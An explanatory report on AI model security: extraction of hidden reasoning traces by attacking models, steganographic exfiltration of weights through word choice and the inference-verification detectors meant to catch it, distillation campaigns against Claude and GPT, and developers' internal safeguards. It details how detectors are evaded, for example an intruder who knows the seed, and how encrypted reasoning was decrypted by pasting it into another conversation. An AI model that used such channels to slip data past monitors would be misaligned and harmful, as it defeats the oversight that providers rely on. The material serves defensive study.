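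The company also tested how easily an attacker could obtain the traces. Six attacking models, with no access to the inside of the system, tried to extract reasoning from OpenAI's models and adapted their methods to the responses. When they targeted reasoning from an earlier request, they succeeded on average 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. For reasoning from the current request, their success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

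An attacker would have needed about 18,500 attempts to collect 10,000 traces at the old rate, and would need five million at the new one. The extra attempts cost more and give the provider many more chances to notice. This makes it harder to copy a model's abilities, which requires a lot of examples, but an attacker who wants a single trace still has a reasonable chance of getting it after a few hundred attempts.

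OpenAI made several changes at once. It trained the new models to refuse requests for their reasoning and added filters that check inputs and outputs. The API now ties the reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and if a customer edits an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed. OpenAI also stopped older models with weaker safeguards from reading the new models' reasoning. The published comparison can't show which change had the largest effect.

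Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the figures, and the company chose the attacking models. An outsider may find an attack that those models didn't. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* reports that academic researchers announced in August 2026 that they had recovered hidden reasoning from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI added protections, but the security firm Xint found a way round them, which OpenAI closed in October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. Both discoveries came before the new safeguards, so they don't prove that the safeguards fail, but they show why a low success rate against known methods is weaker evidence than it looks.

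### Smuggling weights out in ordinary answers

An intruder who has taken over one of the machines that run a model could smuggle data out in the model's answers. Limits on outgoing data would not stop this, because the provider has to let answers through, and a large provider may send out hundreds of gigabytes a day.

The intruder could hide the weights in the choice of words. If "big" and "large" fit a sentence equally well, "big" can stand for 0 and "large" for 1. The customer still receives a sensible answer, so software that looks for strange text would not detect the hidden data, but an accomplice who knows the code can read one binary digit, or bit, from the word chosen.

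*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes detecting the theft of model weights by repeating the model's calculation on a second, trusted machine. The method works because a starting number, the seed, determines the model's seemingly random choices, so a second machine with the same model, prompt and seed should choose the same tokens.

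One common way to choose a token is to add a seeded random number to each token's score and pick the highest total. Suppose "big" scores 5.0 and "large" scores 4.9, and the seed adds 0.1 to "big" and 0.9 to "large". The totals are 5.1 and 5.8, so a machine that follows this procedure will output "large". If the customer received "big", the trusted machine records a mismatch.

Uncompromised machines also produce mismatches. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and this can change which of two nearly equal totals is larger. Rounding could explain a mismatch if the totals differ by 0.001, but a difference of 0.7 is much too large. The detector therefore has to account for how close the totals were.

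The trusted machine can check an answer faster than it could write one, because it already has the finished text and can process all the tokens together, typically three to ten times as fast as generating them one by one. A mathematical proof that the answer was generated correctly would give more certainty, but for models of LLaMA 2's size, such proofs took hundreds to thousands of seconds per token.

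On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with about 30 billion weights, the researchers calculated that their method would limit an undetected thief to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic's capacity for hidden information. Stealing a one-terabyte model through about a terabyte of traffic a day would then take more than 200 days instead of roughly one. The stolen model might be out of date by then, and the security team would have had months to find the intruder. The researchers give the false-alarm rate as below 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another, a large difference for a system that checks millions of tokens.

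*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the earlier rule on four open models, raising an alarm at the first token the rule classed as dangerous. The rule missed every attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed, and it raised a false alarm on every stream of honest traffic. It classed a token as dangerous only if the seed made it unlikely and the model ranked it below eighth place. The intruder used only highly ranked tokens, whereas honest rounding errors occasionally involved lower-ranked ones.

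The comparison is somewhat harsh, because Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how many dangerous tokens should trigger an alarm. It was probably not meant to be hostile, since Keri Warr, an Anthropic researcher, worked on both studies.

The newer detector looks at whole answers and adds up weak evidence. The researchers first measure how often honest answers contain mismatches of various sizes. The detector keeps a score that starts at 1, rises when suspicious mismatches are more frequent than expected and falls when they aren't. It raises an alarm at 200. With honest traffic, the chance of reaching 200 is at most 0.5 per cent, however long the monitoring continues. The researchers allow another 0.5 per cent for errors in the initial measurements, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent. This guarantee holds only while the traffic resembles the sample they measured,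 so a provider would have to measure again after changing its software or attracting a different kind of customer.

The detector was tested on 1,000 streams for each model and attack, each made of 250 answers resampled from recorded ones. An intruder who didn't know the seed triggered the alarm in every stream, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and honest traffic never triggered it.

An intruder who knows the seed is harder to catch, because they can tamper only with decisions so close that rounding might explain the mismatch. Few decisions are that close, so the intruder has to send data more slowly. On Qwen3-32B, the detector caught every such attack that sent 0.0258 bits per token, usually within about 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught none, even at the faster rate of 0.0304 bits per token. Uncompromised machines running that model make larger errors, which makes tampering harder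 to detect.

At 0.0304 bits per token, the intruder sends one bit every 33 tokens. A one-terabyte model contains eight trillion bits, so sending it would take about 263 trillion tokens. If a token takes up about 4.5 bytes of text, sending the whole model at a terabyte of traffic a day would take more than three years, even if the detector never flagged it.

Short secrets would fit into far fewer answers. A 256-bit access key would take about 8,400 tokens, or 30 answers of the length used in the test. The 27-kilobyte description of an algorithmic insight from RAND's half-hour phone call would take about 25,000 answers, a hundred times as many as the researchers monitored in each stream. Longer monitoring might catch it, but a provider sending a terabyte of text a day produces 25,000 answers in about three seconds. An intruder who controlled only one of the provider's machines would have to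 wait longer.

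## Large-scale copying of models through paid access

Through adversarial distillation, a competitor can train a model to program or reason like Claude or GPT using a very large number of good answers from the original, without needing its weights or training data. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government had all accused Chinese developers of doing this.

### How the copying works

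Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so developers there have to get access indirectly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts, spread across Anthropic's API and the cloud companies that offer Claude. When Anthropic bans one account, the reseller replaces it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests used to copy Claude with those of unrelated customers.

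A developer can also train on other people's conversations with a rival's model. It can buy records of them from a data supplier, or secretly forward its own customers' questions to the rival's model, present the answers as its own, and keep both.

People who write their own questions to copy a model focus on the abilities they want, such as programming. In one example from Anthropic, a prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One such request is harmless, but Anthropic received variations of it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Other prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to it.

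The copyist then removes poor answers and trains the student model on the rest. The student reads each prompt and predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

where p₁ is the probability that the student gave to the teacher's first token, p₂ to its second, and so on. Suppose the teacher's answer to a programming question begins "First check whether the file exists", and the student gave "check" a probability of only 5 per cent. That token adds 3.0 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 50 per cent, it adds only 0.7. After many thousands of examples, the student tends to check for the file in problems it has never seen.

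Developers can also copy a model's abilities by having it grade another model's answers. The student model attempts a task, and the teacher model's scores serve as the rewards in reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. The teacher can also be used to write tens of thousands of practice tasks.

Permitted distillation uses the same steps as unauthorised copying, so nobody can tell from the training examples alone whether the model's owner has agreed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, describes distillation as a cheap way to transfer skills from a large model to a small one. OpenAI lets business customers distil its models on its platform, but its terms forbid users to train their own models on its outputs, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual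 property theft is not cool, actually*.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI observed

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for most of the exchanges. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and could compare the traffic with MiniMax's public plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which is hard to explain as ordinary use by unconnected customers.

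Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers a wider group. The table combines the February figures with the September figures reported in unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026).

| Accused developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Method described in September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July | A fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning |
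| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Forwarding Kimi customers' requests |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Forwarding requests from users of coding tools |
| Z.AI | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | 273 fake accounts |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | Not given |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | A proxy network run through a shell company |
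| SenseTime | Not named | No figure | Buying conversations from data suppliers |

These totals don't show how much training data each company obtained. A company copying a model may discard many of the answers, and a coding assistant can make dozens of exchanges to complete one task. Some forwarded requests may have served mainly to give the company's customers better answers.

The customer conversations that Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded sometimes included sensitive information, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026). One contained working login details for a body linked to Russia's defence ministry, unwire.hk reports. If the account is accurate, those customers had their own reason to object, because their sensitive information went to an American company when they thought they were using a Chinese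 service.

OpenAI had already said in early 2025 that it and Microsoft were banning accounts they suspected of distillation. In February 2026 it sent US lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026).

OpenAI published its first detailed account of a single campaign, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, on 30 September. The campaign's operators wanted the model's hidden reasoning rather than its answers. OpenAI's service gives a customer's software an encrypted copy of that reasoning, which the software returns with the next request so that OpenAI needn't store it. The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked a model there to decrypt it and write it out, which would have saved them from having to break the encryption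 themselves.

The activity began at a low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests of this kind from more than 4,000 users, and it later linked more than 15,000 users to similar prompts. It says it had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" to individuals associated with Moonshot but doesn't know whether all the operators were part of the same group.

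OpenAI's claim about actors linked to Moonshot is narrower than saying that Moonshot copied its models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI didn't say how many of the users had links to Moonshot or how many requests succeeded. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) adds that the company offered no hard evidence for the attribution. The evidence that the technique works is stronger, because independent researchers had shown in August that it worked on several providers' models.

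In its November report, which also included its laboratory tests, OpenAI attributed some attempts to DeepSeek and others to people linked to Moonshot, according to OKdiario. By then, OpenAI was taking action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

### The US government's advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the fullest official accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, issued on 8 September 2026. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's knowledge. They do not claim that the government ordered it.

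The advisory lists which models each company allegedly used and for what. Moonshot allegedly trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o and Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product. The agencies also describe software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one, and quality checks for signs that a provider has tampered with its answers.

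Some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, when, of the models listed, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were clearly available. It later updated R1 and V3, which could account for some of the others. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies give, so either the dates or the list must be wrong.

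The advisory also mixes different kinds of conduct. Its list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose permissive licence lets anyone learn from it. Its list of offences for MiniMax includes using Claude Code to write and review the company's own software. That may break Anthropic's rules, but it doesn't necessarily involve copying the model behind Claude Code.

None of this shows that the central accusation is false. Of the six companies, all but StepFun also appear in Anthropic's September report. But the advisory and the report may not be independent, because the agencies depend on developers for much of what they know about traffic to the models. The advisory's descriptions of the companies include no accounts, addresses or sample requests that an outsider could check.

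### How providers detect a campaign

A provider looks for connections between accounts that appear unrelated, such as a shared payment card or shared internet addresses. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times, as if a central system were dividing up the work. It used technical information attached to the requests to trace some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. It also matched details in the Moonshot campaign with the public profiles of senior staff.

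Heavy use is another sign. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, Anthropic counted nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is up to about 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds, day and night. The agencies advise providers to look for such continuous use, and for new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately.

The number of requests per account would not have exposed every campaign. In one ten-day period, Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 accounts, fewer than six per account per day. In the OpenAI case, the operators averaged about four requests each over the two busiest days. Any one of those accounts could pass for an ordinary customer, so the provider has to find them by the content of their requests or the connections between them. When OpenAI identifies such a network, it bans all the accounts together.

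Stricter checks inconvenience honest customers too. A university class, for example, may open fifty accounts on one network in an afternoon and ask similar questions, much as someone copying a model would. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told a US Senate committee in April that American developers had had "mixed success" against misuse in general, not just distillation, and had to balance preventing it against keeping access easy (Toner, 2026).

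The advisory recommends subtly changing the answers that suspected copyists receive. According to Help Net Security, providers can limit how much reasoning they show, vary the style, or quietly switch the user to a weaker model. This could spoil the training data without alerting the copyist, who would otherwise open new accounts. But a customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers and not know why. That risk is smaller once the provider has confirmed the copying, so there is good reason to investigate before making large changes.

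Resold conversations avoid most of these checks. Suppose a programmer uses Claude through a reseller for ordinary work, and the reseller sells the records to a developer. The questions are genuine, and the developer never opens an account, pays Anthropic or connects to its servers. Anthropic might identify the reseller, but the reseller's traffic wouldn't show who later bought the records. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls purchased conversations "an elusive vector". Anthropic still named SenseTime as a buyer, so other evidence can sometimes reveal a sale.

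Examining the finished model is even less conclusive. Press reports in early 2025 said that DeepSeek's chatbot had cited OpenAI's policies in its answers. A model might learn to do this from training on OpenAI's outputs, or from web pages where people had posted conversations with ChatGPT.

### The replies

China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called the advisory's accusations groundless and told Washington to stop smearing Chinese companies, unwire.hk reports. Beijing also warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. Neither response addressed the specific accounts or requests.

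Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. OpenAI and the agencies published their accusations later, so the denial does not address the details of those accusations. Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's report.

DeepSeek gave a fuller answer about R1 when *Nature* published the model's research paper in September 2025. It told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its web data might contain text written by those models, which R1 could have learned from indirectly. These statements cover only R1 and its base model, not the later campaigns that Anthropic describes.

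### Is it theft?

Those who call this copying theft argue that the copyist takes something expensive to produce and pays only for subscriptions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the practice as one way for Chinese developers to make up for the advanced chips that US export controls deny them.

The alternative view is that the copyist has broken a contract. It paid for the answers it received, and the developer still has its model. Fortune (2026) asked where wrongdoing ends and standard industry practice begins. The line is unclear partly because American developers also train their models on other people's material. OpenAI has said that it couldn't train leading models without copyrighted material, and authors have sued it for using their work without consent. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, according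 to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. The agencies nevertheless list xAI's Grok among the models that Chinese companies copied.

The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it doesn't make the copying acceptable. An author whom OpenAI wronged gains nothing when DeepSeek copies OpenAI's models. Still, if learning from someone's published work without permission is legitimate, developers need a reason why learning from a model's paid answers is not. Fraud may be such a reason, since an honest reader of a website doesn't open thousands of accounts under false names. But that reason would not apply to a company that bought the answers openly and broke only the clause against training on them.

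"Theft" also suggests that the copyist has the original, when it has only an imitation that may be worse at everything outside the examples.

Copying raises a concern about safeguards that is separate from the question of ownership. Anthropic says that copied models are unlikely to keep protections against helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. This is plausible, because a model trained only on another model's helpful answers gets no examples of refusals. OpenAI's laboratory study also suggests that some hacking ability can pass from the original model to the copy through harmless programming tasks.

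However, a company that copies a model can add its own safeguards. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude to write acceptable replies to questions about Chinese dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid forbidden subjects. DeepSeek was evidently willing to restrict its models on some subjects. Outsiders can directly test whether the accused companies restrict dangerous requests as carefully, but the accusations don't include such a comparison.

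### How much of a rival's progress copying explains

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' strategy. Scale shows how much a company wanted the answers, but not how much those answers improved its models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, claims more cautiously that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone".

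Copied answers can't have supplied most of the text these models learned from. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens before refining it. Even ten billion copied tokens would be less than 0.1 per cent of that.

A small amount of good material can make a large difference in post-training, as DeepSeek's experiments with R1 show. DeepSeek trained a smaller open model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and the model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a demanding mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead used large-scale reinforcement learning on a model of the same size, that model solved 47 per cent. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges from the February account would have been more than enough for an experiment of this size, though the gain is likely to be smaller when the model being trained is already nearly as good as the one it learns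 from.

Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* suggests that Moonshot may have used OpenAI's models to train Kimi K3, and gives K3's release date as 16 July. OpenAI saw the largest burst of requests more than a week after that date, so that burst can't have helped to build the released model, but the smaller number of requests in early July could have. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said in July that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

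The agencies' claim about Claude Fable 5 faces a similar limit. Anthropic introduced it in June, which left Moonshot about five weeks to collect its answers and train on them. That is probably enough time to refine an existing model, but not to build a new one.

The accusers also gain from a high estimate. Anthropic argues that without knowledge of these campaigns, people mistake Chinese progress for proof that export controls have failed. It has long supported those controls, and OpenAI has asked Congress for legislation and tighter export controls. A finding that rivals succeeded by copying also reassures investors who might otherwise wonder why American models cost so much to train. In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, chose his words carefully, saying that copying lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones (Axios, *U.S.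 accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

The traffic records could still be accurate despite this interest, and Anthropic says that other companies saw the same actors on their own services. Providers could let an independent auditor inspect the records, without publishing customers' conversations, to check whether the accounts were connected and who probably ran them. To measure how much the answers helped, someone would have to train the same model with and without them, and only the accused developer has the data and the unfinished model to do that.

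## What developers and their employees say about security inside the firms

Outsiders who want to know how well a developer protects its models have to rely mostly on what the company publishes and what its staff are willing to say. The company has a reason to sound secure. Former employees may have left before security improved, and some may resent their old managers. Both kinds of account are more useful when compared with each other and checked against actual break-ins.

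### What the companies promise

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* publicly committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. If a model became dangerous enough, Anthropic had to tighten its security whatever its competitors did. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains a weaker promise. It separates Anthropic's own plans, which the company expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do, from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone.

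Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, also recommends minimum levels for the whole field. Both companies borrow RAND's security levels.

| What the model can do | Google DeepMind's recommended level | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's recommendation for the industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help people with modest skills or means to make chemical or biological weapons | SL2 with additions ("2+") | Keep its present protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
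| Replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | No separate level | Extend its present protections to more uses | Roughly SL4 |
| Greatly speed up AI research | SL3 | Research on stronger security; monitoring of all critical development work | Roughly SL4 |
| Fully automate AI research | SL4, if the whole field adopts it | The same | Roughly SL4 |

Google's additions to SL2 are meant to protect against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers. They may include an insider-risk team, identity checks and round-the-clock incident response. Google recommends the same level for models that greatly help with cyberattacks. It acknowledges that states might want such a model, but thinks that automated defences could limit the harm and that higher security would hold back innovation too much. It also adopts RAND's goals without RAND's specific controls, so two companies at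 "SL3" may have quite different defences.

Both companies argue that strict security does little for the world if a thief can take an equally capable model from a careless rival. The argument holds only if such a rival exists, so it doesn't apply to the company with the most capable model. Anthropic partly accepts this. It says that if it had a clear lead with a model that met its threshold for automating AI research, it would delay development until it could argue strongly that it had contained the risk, but only while the lead lasted.

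In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI preferred honesty about these constraints to promises that a company wouldn't keep. It also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review of Google's document, welcomed the higher bar for misuse but found that the company still relies on its own judgment, with limited external accountability.

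Anthropic calls its present protections ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes the list of attackers they should stop, which includes criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state programmes that attack many targets with known techniques. The list leaves out states that develop a new attack specifically for Anthropic and, since May 2025, sophisticated insiders, whether or not they work for a state. Critics object that excluding these insiders exempts hundreds of people who have the opportunity to take the model weights, some of them outside the company.

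Anthropic justified the exemption by arguing that the main danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a widely shared trick for bypassing the safeguards would cause this more easily than theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights anyway. But a single thief could make the weights available to many people by publishing them, as Meta found when LLaMA's weights appeared on a message board.

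OpenAI's position is harder to compare. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires extra security during development for a model that reaches "Critical" capability, even if the company never releases it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out such capability in its Astra model. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company then began rewriting the framework. A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, has said that the security programme protects against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states, but in that statement she did not specify how strong an attack the company expects to withstand.

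Anthropic (2026) also aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027, according to the roadmap it updated in October. The same roadmap gives early 2027 as the earliest plausible date for AI that could fully automate the work of top research teams. If both dates hold, Anthropic could have such a model for months before it finishes the security improvements.

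### How the measures work and what they cost researchers

In 2025, Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data, which slow the copying of weights, and OpenAI listed similar controls that December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis of developers' defences, says that Anthropic enforces its limit in the network, whereas SL4 calls for a limit in hardware. An intruder who gains administrator access can change a network setting remotely, but can't make a device send data faster than its circuits allow. The limit also delays researchers who have a good reason to move a large file, such as a half-trained model that another data centre needs. They have to wait or ask for an exception, which a thief could exploit.

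Requiring two people to approve access to the weights stops an employee, or someone using that employee's account, from opening them alone. Under the plans on Anthropic's policy page (2026), an engineer who wants access confirms their identity with a physical key, gives a reason and waits for another employee to agree. The permission is temporary and covers as little as possible.

Suppose 100 engineers can reach the weights, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of being dishonest or having their account stolen. Without an approval system, the chance that at least one of them could be the route for a theft is 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If a colleague had to approve access, a theft would generally need two such engineers, and the chance of there being at least two is about 26 per cent. Two dishonest engineers would also have to find each other, though an intruder who controlled both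 accounts would not. Approval also interrupts two people's work, and a colleague who gets twenty requests a day may start agreeing without reading them.

Hardware-protected computing, usually called confidential computing, guards against people who run the machines, including a cloud company's staff. The weights stay encrypted in storage and in the computer's main memory, and the chip decrypts them only inside a protected area that even an administrator can't read. Before it receives the decryption key, the chip computes and signs a fingerprint of the software it is about to run. A separate server checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with those of approved programs, and releases the key only if it finds a match, so a thief who adds a program to copy the weights changes the fingerprint and gets no key.

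This method is inconvenient for researchers because they change their code constantly and each new version needs approval. An engineer looking for the cause of a failed training run also can't simply inspect the memory. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), a study of using the method throughout model development was one of the company's candidate security projects in February 2026. In April the company chose two others.

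One of those was a prototype of isolated working environments. Isolation prevents an intruder from controlling a machine over the internet or sending files out through it. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built test environments and was running real work in them to measure how much productivity was lost, though it had put little effort into physical security to match. It plans to run finished models in isolated environments soon.

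OpenAI has gone further with training, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three barriers: restricted permissions for the model, a virtual machine that separates its work from the underlying computer, and a perimeter that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. The company built them after the Hugging Face break-in, mainly to keep its own models in, but they would also hinder a human thief. Because the cluster is offline, a model can't learn by using the live web. OpenAI also monitors its most capable models, and estimates that this adds about 20 per cent to the computing those models use, according to Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*.

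Restricted repositories give each role its own permissions, so that someone who works on the chat interface can't read the training recipe. This limits how much code and documentation a spy or someone using a stolen account can reach. The restrictions have the usual drawbacks of compartmentalisation, and they also prevent engineers from tracing a fault through another team's code. Thiergart warned that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret US government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies.

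Staff vetting can catch a job candidate with a false identity or undisclosed ties. It is much less useful against someone recruited by a foreign intelligence service after being hired, so companies also need to monitor how people use their access. Thiergart thinks US security clearances take too long for the industry, and that many technical staff, some of them perhaps irreplaceable, are not US citizens. A rule limiting work to citizens could therefore halt a project rather than just delay it, as slow checks do.

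Outside attack tests can show which other security measures fail, though they don't block any route of attack themselves. Anthropic planned to have outside specialists imitate a dishonest insider and a compromised supplier, and Google commissions penetration tests, in which hired hackers try to break in. OpenAI uses teams of its strongest models to attack its training systems continuously. The main expense is fixing what the testers find, which often takes engineers off other work.

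### What people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters

In November 2026, The Indian Express published a Reuters report based largely on accounts from five people familiar with OpenAI's security practices. They said staff had been raising concerns with the company's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Some came to think management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

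The complaints were mostly about how much any employee could see. People with access to the main repository could read technical details of sensitive projects they had nothing to do with. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. The repository's size and disorder may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly.

Three of the people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the closed environments, or sandboxes, where researchers test new models. Employees changed these tools to suit their work, and no one consistently checked whether the changes had made the tools less secure.

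In 2023 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", warning that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared it with some board members after that year's intrusion into the staff messaging system. Will DePue, who resigned as a researcher in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" in such a competitive industry.

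The five people who spoke anonymously are a tiny share of OpenAI's past and present staff, and hindsight may have influenced their accounts, which they gave after a run of embarrassing incidents. But other evidence supports much of what they said. Hacktron's researchers reached the main repository through one employee's coding assistant. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, acknowledges that the agents that attacked Hugging Face also broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure by combining previously unknown flaws with leaked passwords and other credentials.

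Widmann said that OpenAI is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. Widmann added that the company's recent actions show that its security programme is working. OpenAI told Reuters that it now reviews its internal tools regularly and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled repositories. One of the five people agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work, so some of the complaints may be out of date.

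OpenAI says its main repository contains neither model weights nor "critical details" of its models, but people familiar with its systems told the Wall Street Journal that it holds the company's algorithmic secrets. The two accounts may rely on different definitions, since a training technique is not necessarily a detail of a particular model. OpenAI may also have moved its most valuable code at some point. Outsiders cannot check either explanation.

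### OpenAI's repairs and test programme

Thibault Sottiaux, an OpenAI executive, moved a quarter of the production engineers to security work in August, according to one of Reuters' sources. The news agency ANI calls them "product engineers" in The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence*. Neither agency says how many engineers were moved or for how long. The engineers used Codex to reproduce reported flaws in isolated environments and prepare fixes for review.

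On 2 November, after Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced another of these "sprints" and said that Cathedral, which had just tested Anthropic, would take part. Cathedral's researchers will work with OpenAI's staff, using the company's models to look for weaknesses, and will check that fixes work, according to India TV's *OpenAI partners with Cathedral to find security flaws*.

OpenAI also more than quadrupled its rewards for serious flaws. KultureGeek's *OpenAI s'allie à d'anciens cyber-agents du DOGE pour renforcer sa sécurité* reports that an exceptional discovery can now earn up to $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses. Hacktron received $6,500. Higher rewards strengthen the incentive to report a flaw rather than sell it, though a state or criminal group may still pay more.

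The programme addresses the criticism that OpenAI didn't test its tools, but whether it deals with wide internal access is less clear. A sprint is good at finding faulty software, while deciding which colleagues should lose access to which documents is a management problem that recurs whenever a team changes. Because Cathedral works for OpenAI, outsiders will learn only what the two companies choose to publish.

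### Outside estimates

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have begun work on SL4 and that some were much further behind. She based this on her contact with the companies and noted that none publishes its level. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put leading developers broadly at SL3, citing public documents and reported incidents.

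Neither estimate involved an inspection or an attempt to steal a model. No developer claims that it can already stop a determined operation by a leading state, and on this point the estimates match the companies' own accounts.

The agreement is weaker on insider threats. SL3 is supposed to cover them, but Anthropic's current standard excludes sophisticated insiders. Either Anthropic's defences are stronger than what it has committed to, or "broadly SL3" overstates its security.

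For algorithmic insights, OpenAI looks worse. Even RAND's second level for insights includes keeping details from employees who don't need them. If any employee with access to the code could read about unrelated sensitive projects, OpenAI didn't meet that requirement at the time. The SL3 estimate and the staff complaints could both be right if OpenAI guarded its weights well but shared its research widely among staff.

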